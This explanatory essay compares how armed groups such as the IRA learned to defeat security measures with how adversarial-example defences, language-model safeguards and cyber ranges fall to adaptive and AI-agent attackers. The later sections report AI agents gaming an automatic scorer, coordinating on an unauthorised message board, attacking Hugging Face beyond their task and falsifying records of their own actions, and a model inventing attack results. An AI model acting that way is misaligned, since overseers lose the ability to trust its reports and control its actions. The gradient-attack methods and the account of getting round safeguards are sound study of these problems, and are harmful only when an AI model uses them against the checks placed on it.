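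RAND's cases probably make adaptation look more successful than it usually is. RAND relied on public information and accepts that the groups probably never overcame some defences that governments have not discussed publicly. All four groups were also large or long-lived enough to attract detailed study.

Getting round a defence can also take a lot of effort. Some countermeasures are easy, such as wearing a baseball cap to hide from a camera, but others add work to every operation. IRA members had to search cars, buildings and weapons for tracking and listening devices, and a single careless search could expose them. RAND calls this lasting burden a "drag" on the group. The burden was heavier for the small IRA cells in England than for the larger organisation in Northern Ireland, which had more people to share the work. Brendan Hughes, a senior IRA member, said that British technology had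 brought the group almost to a standstill.

Defeating a security measure can also harm a group's cause. The IRA built larger bombs to overcome barriers that kept vehicles away from targets, but the bombs damaged the homes of people whose support it wanted. The Tamil Tigers decided against larger bombs for this reason. A defence that attackers know how to beat may therefore still prevent attacks if beating it has drawbacks they are unwilling to accept.

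### The contest over remote detonation

The IRA's use of radio-controlled bombs led to a long contest with the British security forces. The British first responded by transmitting signals to set off the bombs early, a method already described in books published in 1975. This was of limited use in cities, where an early explosion could still kill people.

Later British equipment jammed the signal so that the bomb did not explode. The IRA changed its signals, the British adapted their equipment, and the two sides repeated this several times. The IRA also tried different ways of triggering bombs and returned to older ones that did not use radio. RAND does not date these moves, and some probably overlapped, so nobody can calculate from its account how long each round lasted.

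At one stage, the IRA's bombs stopped going off as planned and the group could not find out why. It had to make changes by trial and error until the bombs worked again. This was slow and wasteful because the group learned little from a failed attack. When a bomb does not go off, the bomber may not know whether the enemy jammed it or the builder made a mistake.

The jammers may also have created a new weakness. A former IRA leader claimed that the group learned to detect the jammers' transmissions and use them to target soldiers. According to other accounts, the British could similarly locate bombers from their signals.

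One history says the IRA turned more to snipers because the army had succeeded at jamming. Even if that is right, jamming may have saved lives, because a sniper usually kills fewer people than a large bomb, but RAND does not compare the casualties.

Some armed groups could overcome a defence much faster than others. RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005) reports that when the Lebanese group Hizballah had trouble with jamming, it obtained better equipment from its state sponsors. The IRA had to solve the problem itself, which took time and skill it could have used elsewhere. How long a defence lasts therefore depends partly on what help the attacker can get.

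### How a group learns

*Aptitude for Destruction* examines learning in five groups, including the IRA, Hizballah and Jemaah Islamiyah. It divides organisational learning into four processes: acquiring knowledge, interpreting it, distributing it to the members who need it, and storing it for later use. A group that fails at any of these may repeat its mistakes even if some members have learned from them.

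The IRA's mortars illustrate all four. As the security forces fortified their bases, the IRA decided to build a weapon that could fire over the walls. It reportedly learned the basics from military reference books. Some of the first shells landed on homes and schools, some did not explode, and some blew up in the tube and killed the people firing them.

Interpretation meant working out why each attack had failed. Members who fired the mortars could correct their own tactics, but only the IRA's engineers could fix technical faults, so reports had to reach them. The engineers then changed the design and distributed new models. In 1985, the IRA fired nine mortars at a police station in Newry and killed nine officers. An attack with a single mortar three months earlier may have been a rehearsal. The group eventually became skilled enough to use mortars against Downing Street and Heathrow Airport.

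Storing knowledge makes the learning organisational, because the knowledge then survives the loss of the person who had it. The authorities captured Gabriel Cleary, the IRA's director of engineering, in 1987. The group kept introducing better mortars during his five years in prison, so other members must have shared his knowledge. However, the IRA relied on one American engineer to develop anti-aircraft missiles, and it lost his early results when the authorities arrested him.

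### Written instructions and practised skill

Explicit knowledge is anything a group can write down or buy, including manuals, plans and weapons. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgement that people develop through practice. A bread recipe is explicit knowledge that people can copy in seconds. Knowing by touch when the dough is ready is tacit, and people usually learn it by baking, preferably beside someone who already has the skill. Kenney had earlier studied drug cartels and other transnational criminal organisations as groups that learn.

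The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that money and written knowledge are not always enough. It spent heavily on biological weapons but failed repeatedly, which RAND attributes to its lack of relevant experience. It also obtained plans for a Russian rifle, though it had little experience making firearms. The IRA was better prepared for new firearms because it had been machining its own for years.

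Even experienced members may not be able to take a group's skills with them when they leave. Some of the republican groups that broke away from the IRA recruited from its ranks, yet police experts told RAND that several had returned to simpler methods after failing at more advanced ones. The skills probably depended on a team and its workshops as well as on individuals.

This distinction helps predict which defences will fail quickly. All four groups in the 2007 study avoided forms of communication that they thought the authorities could monitor, and all four learned to use people who did not match the profile of a terrorist. Once one group has found a countermeasure as simple as avoiding telephones, others can copy it from a manual or a website. The way round the car immobiliser spread less easily because it took technical skill.

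### What slows learning

Secrecy makes every part of learning harder. A group that divides itself into isolated cells loses less when the police penetrate one of them, but its members can't easily discuss their mistakes. Patrizio Peci, a leader of Italy's Red Brigades, said that when the group was small, its members studied the errors that had led to arrests, but that general discussion became almost impossible as the group grew and split into compartments. The IRA also moved to a cell structure, but never completely, partly because members still had to pass on some skills in person.

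Armed groups lose experienced members to arrest and death. Early in its campaign, the IRA lost more members to its own bombs than to the British Army. In a suicide attack, the person who learned most about what happened can't report back, so the group needs other members to observe the attack and record the lessons.

The IRA unit in South Armagh shows the value of keeping a team together. Its members worked together for many years, and the unit made fewer mistakes and suffered fewer arrests than any other IRA brigade. It often introduced weapons and tactics that the rest of the organisation later used.

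Most groups also have few chances to test their weapons and methods. Testing requires a safe place, and *Aptitude for Destruction* finds a clear difference between the groups that had one and those that did not. Tests can expose the group too. IRA experiments caused explosions in remote areas, and people living near Aum Shinrikyo's facilities complained of strange smells, although nobody understood at the time what they meant. A group without a safe place has to learn from real attacks. On Christmas Eve 2000, Jemaah Islamiyah planted 38 bombs, and almost half failed to explode. Its later bombs were more reliable, but by then it had lost the advantage of surprise.

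A group can lose members, weapons, money and public support when an experiment fails, so its leaders may become reluctant to try another. IRA leaders tended to defend units whose experiments went wrong, which encouraged others to try new things. The IRA would have learned less if its leaders had punished failure. These constraints on learning may not slow an AI attacker, since several of them depend on human memory, fear and mortality.

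Many armed groups never learn to defeat security measures. RAND chose groups with a reputation for innovation, so its cases can't show how often groups learn well. It also mentions several groups that did not learn well. The Tupac Katari Guerrilla Army in Bolivia, which had about 100 members, lasted two years and could not continue after the authorities captured its leaders. Other groups carried out a handful of attacks and disappeared. Fixed defences may work indefinitely against attackers like these.

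### Advice to designers

RAND wrote its 2007 study for the US Department of Homeland Security, which had to decide which defences to buy. The study concludes that relying on fixed defences is "a limiting strategy", because a country is open to attack once someone gets through them. It recommends a variety of measures that defenders can adjust and move as attackers find weak points.

RAND's first recommendation is to test a defence before installing it, by asking people to try to defeat it as an attacker would. It recommends this even for systems that attackers never see. The IRA had no access to the computer that British forces used to check vehicles, but it could still fool the system by making its cars look like those of law-abiding owners.

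Designers should also ask what an attacker would need to know and how they might find out. IRA members known to the police would sometimes enter an area just to see how the security forces reacted. Attackers who can see a defence's limit can also work out how much it takes to overwhelm it. The IRA learned how many bomb disposal teams were on duty in Belfast. At one point there were three, so a few real bombs among many hoaxes could keep them all busy.

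RAND wants defences that can change. Guards at a site might vary their patrols, or move barriers and close some buildings at the first sign of an attack. Some of what an attacker had learned about the site would then be out of date.

A new defence can also make the attacker more dangerous. Pressure from security forces tends to remove a group's least capable members and leave a more skilled core. Israeli measures gave Palestinian groups a reason to seek expertise from Hizballah, and those ties could help them with much more than evading the measures. RAND therefore advises designers to consider how a defence is likely to change the attacker, as well as whether it will work.

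Finally, planners should expect attackers to defeat most defences eventually, and should keep alternatives in reserve. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose attackers need *L* months to defeat each new defence, and defenders then need *R* months to replace it. The defence is effective for this share of the time:

*L* / (*L* + *R*)

If attackers need 6 months to defeat a defence and defenders then need 18 months to replace it, the target has effective protection 25% of the time. If defenders already have a partly developed alternative that they can install in 2 months, the share rises to 75%. If attackers then learn to defeat each defence in 1 month, the share falls to 33%, even with a 2-month replacement. The example treats a defeated defence as worthless, which is too pessimistic because, as RAND describes, it can still hinder attackers.

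Reserves cost money, and so do defences that attackers soon defeat. RAND suggests that planners compare the price of a defence with the price to attackers of getting round it. An expensive camera system that people can defeat by wearing a cap is a poor purchase unless its operators can change how it works. Planners should also count the privacy and time that the public loses to a measure, because those losses continue after the measure stops protecting anyone.

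### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced a much faster contest over jamming. Both sides use large numbers of small drones, usually controlled by radio, and try to jam each other's radio links. Phachulia (2026) writes in *Innovation Under Fire* that Ukraine has cut development cycles from the usual years to weeks or even days.

Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) estimates that Russian changes follow Ukrainian innovations by three to six months. Defense.info is a commentary site, so this is better evidence of the rough scale of the delay than of its exact length. By the formula above, a side whose innovations lasted three to six months and took one month to replace would be ahead 75% to 86% of the time. With a two-year peacetime development cycle, it would be ahead only 11% to 20% of the time.

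Russia has sometimes led Ukraine in adapting, though Defense.info describes it as mostly reacting. According to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025), Russia was the first to use small attack drones guided through a fibre-optic cable, which resist jamming because they don't depend on radio. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that these drones have severely limited the effect of electronic warfare on drones and are also harder to detect. Like the IRA when it returned to older triggers, Russia overcame jamming by giving up radio, so improving the jammers does not help against these drones.

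Other moves in the war also match RAND's strategies. Ukraine attacks the defence directly by striking Russian jamming and radar sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Russia sends cheap decoys with its long-range attack drones, forcing Ukraine to use up costly air defences, much as the IRA's hoaxes occupied the bomb disposal teams.

The number of attempts helps to explain why both sides learn so quickly. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses "at 10,000 a month"* quotes an estimate from earlier in the war by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and Russia had at least one major jamming system for roughly every 10 kilometres of front. A lost drone costs money, but its pilot is usually somewhere else and can tell the manufacturer what happened and try again. The IRA made far fewer attempts, and when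 one failed, it could lose the people who knew how to make the next one work.

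## Why did published defences against adversarial examples keep failing?

Even in Ukraine, the attacker usually loses a drone with each failed attempt. Someone attacking an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, loses only a little computing time and can try again at once. Research on such attacks therefore comes close to a pure test of static hardening. When one team publishes a fixed defence, other researchers can attack it as many times as they like, and they have usually beaten it.

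### How an adversarial example works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard demonstrations, which Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues recall in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), a classifier takes a panda for a gibbon or a cat for guacamole. For a picture *x* whose correct label is *y*, an altered picture *x′* is an adversarial example if

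D(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε and f(*x′*) ≠ *y*

Here f is the classifier, D measures how much the two pictures differ, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A common limit lets each pixel change by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, or about 3%, which people rarely notice.

Attackers seldom find such pictures by guessing. They choose a loss function, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse, and calculate its gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise that number fastest. They then take many small steps in that direction. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write each step as

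*x*(i + 1) = Proj(*x*(i) + α × *g*(i))

where *g*(i) is the direction of the gradient at step i, α is the size of the step, and Proj trims any change that goes over the limit. After perhaps a thousand steps, the picture looks the same to a person but the classifier gives it the wrong label.

A defence needs a threat model, which describes the attackers it is meant to stop. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that it should cover the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one, as when a malware writer wants a scanner to label a malicious program harmless. The capabilities include the limit ε. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see the answers.

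The usual rule in security is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Defenders may still keep a small secret if they can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out by using the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, but a fixed number secretly added to every output of a classifier fails the second, because an attacker can find it by comparing actual outputs with expected ones.

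### Old attacks and adaptive attacks

The easiest way to test a new defence is to run existing attacks against it, but this is a weak test because researchers developed those attacks against earlier defences. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence being tested. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks of very limited use.

The word "adaptive" has a second meaning in computer security. *PIPETTE* (2026) separates "defense-adaptive" attackers, who know the defence, from "iterative-adaptive" ones, who improve an attack by repeatedly trying it on the target. The IRA was mostly iterative-adaptive when it adjusted its bombs by trial and error after they were jammed. A white-box attacker on a classifier is both, because they know the defence and can practise on a private copy of it.

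Even with good attacks, an evaluator can add up the results wrongly. Let *s*(*a*, *x*) be 1 if the classifier still labels picture *x* correctly after attack *a*, and 0 if it does not. The evaluator should report

mean over *x* of [ min over *a* of *s*(*a*, *x*) ]

and should not report

min over *a* of [ mean over *x* of *s*(*a*, *x*) ]

The first formula takes the worst result for each picture across all the attacks, then averages over the pictures. The second averages over the pictures for each attack separately, then reports the result for the most successful attack. Suppose there are ten pictures, and one attack fools the classifier on pictures 1 to 5 and another on pictures 4 to 8. Each attack alone leaves the classifier right on half the pictures, so the second formula gives 50%. But an attacker who can choose between the two would leave it right only on pictures 9 and 10, so the first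 formula gives 20%. Carlini and colleagues say the two figures are often close in practice, but only the first is a fair measure of the defence.

Random tests can miss the worst case. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

### The record from 2017 to 2020

Researchers had struggled to build classifiers that labelled adversarial examples correctly, so by 2017 several teams were trying to detect and reject the examples instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose them, and defeated all ten. Five gave no extra protection against an attacker who knew about them, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

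One defence trained the classifier to detect adversarial examples by putting them in a separate category. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of them when the attacker did not know about the detector. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and detector together, they succeeded every time, and they had to alter the pictures only about 10% more than was needed to fool the classifier alone. The detector had learned to recognise examples made by one kind of attack, so an attacker who knew this could make a different kind.

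Many of the next defences interfered with the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks beat six of those completely and one partly.

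A defence with obfuscated gradients removes the information that guides the attack but leaves the adversarial examples in place. The attacker is like a walker in fog who finds a hilltop by always stepping where the ground rises. If someone rebuilt the hillside as flat terraces, the walker would feel no slope and might stop, but the hilltop would still be there. Some defences in the study made the gradient vanish or point the wrong way, others made it change randomly, and others made it too large or too small to use.

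Athalye and colleagues got around each kind by replacing the stepped part of the calculation with a smooth approximation, averaging the gradient over many random versions, or rewriting the problem so that the gradient became usable. The table compares the accuracy that designers reported under their own attacks with the accuracy under the new ones. The rows use different sets of images, so they don't show which defence was best.

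| Defence | Designers' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding pixel brightness in coarse steps | 50% | 0% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the picture | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the picture with a second model | 46% | 9% |
| Simplifying or rebuilding the picture | over 60% | 0% |

When testing the random-resizing defence, its designers tried only a few fixed patterns of resizing and dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead optimised over the whole range of patterns.

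These early failures changed how researchers tested defences. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then got round all thirteen of the recent defences they selected from leading conferences, though almost all had already undergone some adaptive testing. In most cases, their attacks reduced accuracy to that of an ordinary model. The attacks required no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried.

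Published defences kept failing partly because designers often tested them with attacks that had been adapted to someone else's defence. A badly built attack can also make a classifier seem as robust as a strong defence would. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend checking the attack itself. For example, an attacker with no limit on changes can turn every picture solid grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. If one appears to do better, the test is faulty. A designer who has spent months on a defence has little incentive to look for such faults.

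*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) shows that a designer's own test can mislead. The defence planted a deliberate weakness in the network so that attacks would move towards it and leave a recognisable trace. Its designers measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the designers reported at least 0.97 against existing attacks. Carlini's first attack reduced this to 0.46, and an improved one reduced it to 0.02. The first attack used the same formula as the designers' own adaptive test, and Carlini could not explain why theirs had failed to break the defence.

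Carlini recorded the whole attack, which took two and a half hours from first opening the code. By his account, that was not unusually quick. But he broke only the basic version of the defence. The designers changed it before their paper appeared, and he did not test the new version.

Some of these studies chose defences in ways that made it hard to pick only easy targets. Carlini and Wagner took the first papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues took every paper from one conference that met their conditions. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to cover different ideas, before they knew which would fail. They don't claim that the underlying techniques are worthless, and a better version of one might work. But few people were checking defences. In 2019, about ten papers proposed defences for every paper that re-tested earlier ones.

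### What survived

Two of the nine defences at ICLR 2018 did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for either. Both used adversarial training. At each step, the trainer creates adversarial examples against the current network, then adjusts the network to label them correctly. Because the network is trained against the worst change the trainer can find within the limit ε, the defence does not depend on recognising signs of a particular attack.

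The better of the two kept only 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, when an attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3%. An ordinary network scores about 95% on the unaltered photographs and close to zero under such attacks. Adversarial training also requires generating new attacks throughout training, which made it difficult to use on much larger collections of images. It gives only limited protection against kinds of changes that were not used in training.

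Adding another defence to adversarial training sometimes made it worse. The coarse-brightness method combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The combined model had trained against a weak attack, so it had learned to resist only that attack. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several later combinations.

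Certified defences offer a mathematical proof that no change smaller than ε can alter the label of a given picture, whatever method the attacker invents. If the proof is correct, an adaptive attacker can't wear down this static protection, but Carlini and colleagues listed serious limits in 2019. The proof covers only pictures that have been checked and guarantees nothing about new ones. Most methods needed a network designed for the purpose, and checking even a modest ordinary network often took too much computing. The proofs also held only for small changes. The best defences without proofs appeared to resist changes many times larger, although the record of failed defences gives some reason to doubt this.

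Both kinds of protection lasted longer than the other defences because they covered a whole class of attacks in advance. But they apply only within the threat model, so an attacker who can go outside it doesn't have to defeat them. A classifier that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail when someone rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object.

### Agents that design the attack

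In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied. Someone had to read each paper and its code, guess where the weakness lay and build an attack for it. If that remained true, the supply of experts would limit how many defences could be broken.

Five years later, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could do this work. They collected 51 working implementations of published defences, along with 24 simplified versions from a course for people learning to attack classifiers. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and had to alter the pictures to fool it. The agent succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. Later that year, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025)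 published the final version, with newer models. The table combines results from both versions.

| AI model | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The exercises used the same kinds of defence as the real code, rewritten to be easy to follow. The gap between the columns therefore reflects the difficulty of working with messy research software more than the strength of the defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real defences running in the form it needed, and it successfully attacked 11. None of the models in the preprint broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a software library, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 31%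 of the other 35.

Old and confusing code is poor protection because an attacker with better programming skills can get past it without any new insight into the defence. The success rate against real defences more than doubled between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4, while the score on exercises barely changed. These figures are from 2025, and newer models can probably do better.

Researchers had already published attacks on some of these defences, and the models may have seen those attacks in training, although giving an agent the earlier attack paper did not help much. The agent was built for this one task, and general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The preprint gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet six real-world successes in one place and nine in another.

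Cost matters as much as the success rate. An attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.51 per defence on average. At a 13% success rate, that is roughly $4 for each real defence broken, compared with a couple of hours of an expert's time. At that price, an attacker can afford to try every defence on the list, even though most attempts fail.

Safeguards for language models have also kept failing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve published safeguards, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of them had found attack success rates near zero. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents, mostly by recombining known ideas, devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 earlier ones.

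### Does the lesson apply outside the laboratory?

The lesson from these failures applies best where an attacker can obtain the defence, or something like it, and practise in private. Someone who writes malicious software can install the victim's antivirus program and keep changing the code until the program no longer detects it. Researchers broke car immobilisers under similar conditions, with the device in hand and nobody watching. Passing a test against past attacks is hardly any evidence that such a defence will keep working.

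Even a hidden defence may fail if a similar one is public. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues attacked commercial AI systems that describe and judge images, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without knowing their inner workings. They altered pictures to fool freely available models, using techniques known for over a decade, and the same pictures often fooled the commercial systems. In tests on misidentifying people and evading filters for sexual content, the attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time across six systems. The researchers note that a real attacker could do better by testing pictures on a private account before using them in public. They call robustness to such pictures "still largely unsolved".

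The lesson is weaker where each attempt risks detection. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that black-box attacks on a classifier could take more than 100,000 queries. Suppose the operator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing each query, and permanently blocks the attacker after noticing one. The attacker's chance of completing 100,000 queries is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.005%. An attack that needs only 100 queries would go unnoticed 99% of the time. Monitoring can therefore stop a long search, but it does almost nothing against an attacker who has practised elsewhere and needs only a few live attempts.

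LoJack made searching risky for American car thieves in the same way. Thieves could not safely find out which cars had a transmitter, so this information was like a secret in a classifier that an attacker cannot safely extract.

Attackers on a classifier also get unusually good feedback. After every step, they can use the gradient to see how to improve the picture, even when it has not yet fooled the classifier. The IRA, by contrast, often learned only that a bomb had not gone off, and a burglar who finds a door locked doesn't learn how close it came to opening. Where attackers learn this little from failure, a defence may last much longer than an equally imperfect one in software.

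Researchers who study adversarial examples set a standard that most social defences don't need to meet. Nasr and colleagues say they ask whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Athalye and colleagues argue that a classifier is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That makes sense for an attack that can run overnight on a computer. But a tenfold increase in the time needed to steal a car would deter many thieves, and steering locks and immobilisers were useful for years even though determined professionals could beat them. A defence that counts as broken in this research might still prevent most of the harm if its attackers are impatient, unskilled or afraid of being caught.

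Athalye and colleagues observe that a combination of defences against adversarial examples is usually not much stronger than its strongest part, because the attacker can optimise against all of them at once. Layers add more protection in physical security, where an intruder who has to get through a fence, a guard and a locked control room must succeed at each in turn and may be caught at any of them. This advantage shrinks if the attacker can rehearse the whole sequence beforehand, for instance on a copy of a company's network.

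The research may understate the difficulty of defence in one respect. Its attackers had to keep every change to an input below a fixed size, ε, because a larger change would not have counted as beating the defence. Criminals and hostile agents have no such limit, and a blocked fraudster can telephone the victim instead. Cheap automation helps them most with work that defenders cannot observe. Live attempts remain risky, so an AI agent's success against a real system depends heavily on whether anyone notices its failures and can cut off its access.

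## What do AI attackers do today when an attack fails?

An AI agent can learn from a failed attack in three ways.

- Within one run: the agent keeps track of what it has tried and uses this to choose its next step. What it has learned is usually lost when the run ends.
- Across copies: agents share notes, so one agent's failure can save the others from repeating it.
- Across generations: developers train a new model, which may succeed where the old one failed.

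Of the three kinds of learning, only training changes the underlying model. The other two depend on notes that the agents keep. Most of the evidence comes from simulated attacks on computer networks and from tests in which agents went beyond their instructions.

### Within one run

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds practice networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours.

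In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It kept making progress up to AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This may be because it learned from dead ends, or just because it had more chances to guess.

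The range had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI reported in May that a newer version of the model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement could be luck, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes in twenty runs about 18% of the time. But the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

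Even a 30% success rate is enough for an attacker who can retry freely, but on a real network each failed run would give the defenders a chance to notice the attack.

Better evidence of learning within a run comes from a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

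The two models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. An agent that can test the possible causes of a failure one at a time learns more from each failure, and may need far fewer attempts than the IRA did when it adjusted its bombs by trial and error.

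A test on industrial equipment by the consultancy Booz Allen had similar results. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models changed their approach when blocked and met every objective in eight scenarios. Booz Allen ran the test in an isolated laboratory. The company sells security services, so it has some interest in alarming results.

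### Mistakes in a real campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its Claude models against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from exploring a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

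The attackers' software chose its next requests to Claude based on what it had already found. It also kept a record, so a campaign could continue after an interruption and Claude could use what it had learned in earlier sessions.

But Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details, but they did not work. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

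False reports are particularly harmful to learning, because an agent that records a failure as a success will base its next steps on that error. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and 10 succeed. If it reports all 10 but also reports 9 of the 90 failures as successes, 9 of its 19 reported successes are false. The attacker must check all 19 or risk wasting time on the false ones.

Anthropic's account leaves room for doubt about how independent the AI was. The company could see only the group's use of Claude, and it inferred the AI's share of the work partly from the speed and number of requests. Its report includes no network addresses, samples of malicious code or other technical traces that outside researchers could use to check the account. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the report's argument that organisations should use AI for defence, because it could sell them that service.

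Newer models may make fewer false claims. In Zero Energy, the models had to obtain a specific secret, and a false claim to have it would have been easy to expose.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions later attacks involving AI on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These are weak evidence about how AI responds to failure, because in an "AI-assisted" attack a person may have used AI for only one step.

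### Across copies that share notes

The most detailed evidence of agents learning from one another comes from an OpenAI test that went wrong in July 2026. OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents exercises from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known vulnerability to break into a program. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone.

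Some exercises turned out to be impossible because nobody could break in using the specified vulnerability. Agents given these exercises looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examines what happened next. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

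The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues think the agents put this ahead of finding the answers to their exercises, since many had already concluded that their own exercise was impossible. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face.

One agent's discovery spread quickly. Early on 11 July, an agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. After a second agent reproduced the result and posted it on the board, hundreds of others left what they were doing and joined in. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part.

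Some agents also risked failing their own exercise to learn something for the others, and several crashed or ended their own runs doing so. In some experiments, information reached the board even after the agent that set them up had stopped running. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved several things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

The group was much worse at checking its assumptions. Within hours, it had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. The agents did not use this method because they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have cheated with this method. Instead, they spent days looking for a way round the supposed check, and did not find a general one during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied.

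Sharing notes made this mistake worse. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own exercise, fearing that the scorer would disqualify them for it. A lone agent with the same false belief would have wasted only its own time. Wijk and colleagues can't tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them, since they sometimes duplicated work or got into conflicts.

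About 7% of the agents whose records the investigators studied falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only in small tests. When agents gave a reason, they said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. The tampering still matters to defenders, who often rely on such records to find out what an attacker did.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI to investigate, and so much material that they left most of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details, though the investigators say it removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. Agents had communicated in this way before, since OpenAI has said that they had used unauthorised message boards during training since May.

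### Across generations

The Zero Energy results show how much can change from one model to the next. The figures below come from Help Net Security and from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
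| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One defence stopped every attack by GPT-5.6 Sol but none of the completed attacks by its successors. The gap between the two Astra models is smaller, but an attacker with a fixed budget could still attack about two and a half times as many networks with the newer one.

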